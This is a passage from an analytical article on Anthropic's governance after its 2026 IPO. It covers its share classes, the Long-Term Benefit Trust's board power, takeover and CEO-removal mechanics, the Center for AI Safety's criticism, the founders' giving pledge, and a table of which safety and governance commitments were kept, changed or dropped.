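| A | Public investors and co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
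| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the Trust's right to a fourth seat to February 2026 and notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were refused, the Trust could fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

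The founders' voting majority was new. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company's argument in the filing that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warns public investors in the filing that they generally cannot affect any stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

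The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

A majority of the members must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, which lets the public decide. With seven members, the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, need two others to vote with them. The arrangement ends only after the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days, so it could continue with just three members. If the Amodeis were two of those three, they would be a majority and control 50.1% of the general vote.

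Once Class F is gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, with only one group elected each year. Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because it prevents a new owner from replacing most of the board at once.

### Replacing the chief executive

If the Trust's four board seats are full and those directors agree, they can dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive against the wishes of the other three directors. The founders can't use their 50.1% to remove the Trust's directors. Amodei would probably keep his board seat, because the founders control the vote for it.

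Dismissing him would be much harder if a seat were empty. A motion to dismiss him would fail on a three-to-three vote, even if his conflict of interest prevented him from breaking the tie. The trustees would first have to elect a fourth director, which would give him time to organise.

He would also have a formal way to fight back. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some issues. Anthropic's staff might be able to achieve by voting what OpenAI's staff, who had no vote, achieved in November 2023 by threatening to leave.

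The directors would also have to consider Anthropic's suppliers. The company has contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner found that some suppliers hold non-voting shares and also have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. He found no sign that any supplier had used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic, but Microsoft's role in OpenAI's crisis shows that a supplier can have considerable influence without a board seat.

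### Selling the company

Selling a Delaware company normally requires approval from its board and from the holders of a majority of its voting stock. The Trust's directors and the founders could therefore each reject an offer that the other group wanted. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google, which together owned 28% of the company after the offering, would normally have no vote.

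Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also gives its directors more freedom to refuse a takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis compares this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors could hardly reject the offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Anthropic's directors could give weight to who would control its AI when deciding on such an offer.

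Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of any transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. That would help against a sale of the technology alone. None of these rules would stop a larger company from hiring most of Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection's.

### Amending the Trust

Class T has no expiry date, but the Trust's powers are not permanent. In the certificate that applied just before the listing, loops found no way for stockholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required its consent and large majorities of several other classes. Loops suspected that the mechanism for overriding the Trust was in the Trust Agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported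 that the agreement's terms were still undisclosed four days before the filing.

If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, the power to overrule the Trust has passed from outside investors to the founders and employees. Jaan Tallinn and the other investors in Anthropic's first round used to have some power to protect the Trust, but none of the five classes in the filing preserves a separate vote for them.

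This change has some advantages. Investors have an obvious reason to remove trustees who reduce profits, while many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. Requiring two groups to agree also protects the Trust better than letting the founders act alone. But the trustees are supposed to check the people who run Anthropic, and those people can now seek support from employees, who report to them and own stock.

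Anthropic has also planned for Class T passing to someone with no commitment to its mission, or disappearing. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But experts told the Associated Press, in the ABC News article, that a company has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit and how to measure it. Since the listing, stockholders have needed only $2 million of stock to challenge those choices in court, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. The law still gives the directors wide latitude, however.

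Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at the company can actually block a decision. On paper, both the founders and the directors elected by the Trust can refuse a sale, but only those directors can refuse to release a dangerous model, because stockholders do not vote on releases. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. However, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors elected by the Trust, Narasimhan and Liddell. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which receives advance notice of new trustees.

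### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite warning against it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, Anthropic's first lead investor. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

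The accusation about self-improving AI fits Anthropic's core business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in its filing that it expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. It also warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow frontier model development only if the rest of the industry does too.

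That condition follows the same reasoning as the February revision. It is a serious answer to people who want Anthropic to stop even if its competitors continue, but a poor answer to the claim that Anthropic is unsafe. A company can be more careful than its competitors and still be building something it cannot control. The number of signatures shows how widely people share the concern, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

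### The founders' giving pledge

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The Associated Press describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which would also cover their other assets. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. At $83 a share, the pledge was worth roughly

7 × 240 million × $83 × 0.8 = $112 billion.

The founders owned about 10% of the company before the offering, so keeping the pledge would reduce their stake to about 2%. Normally they would lose votes with every share they gave away, but Class F prevents this. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also means the founders could control most stockholder votes while bearing very little of the financial loss from their own bad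 decisions.

The accounts of the pledge don't include a deadline or the name of anyone who could enforce it. Anthropic made a separate, firmer contribution by putting 846.8 million of its own shares into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They have no votes, so the fund cannot influence Anthropic.

### What became of each commitment

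It is generous to say that the commitment to a Trust-elected board majority was kept, because the trustees elected that majority late and then let it lapse by leaving a seat empty.

| Commitment | Outcome by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities (2023) | Dropped | Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026 |
| Fixed safeguards for each level of capability (2023) | Changed | A roadmap and risk reports have largely replaced them |
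| A board majority elected by the Trust (2023) | Kept | The Trust elected its fourth of seven directors in April 2026 |
| Limits on who can overrule the Trust (2023) | Changed | The founders and employees can reportedly do so together |
| Public benefit status (2021) | Kept | Anthropic retained it when it listed |
| Founders' gift of 80% of their equity | Untested | The pledge has no known deadline |
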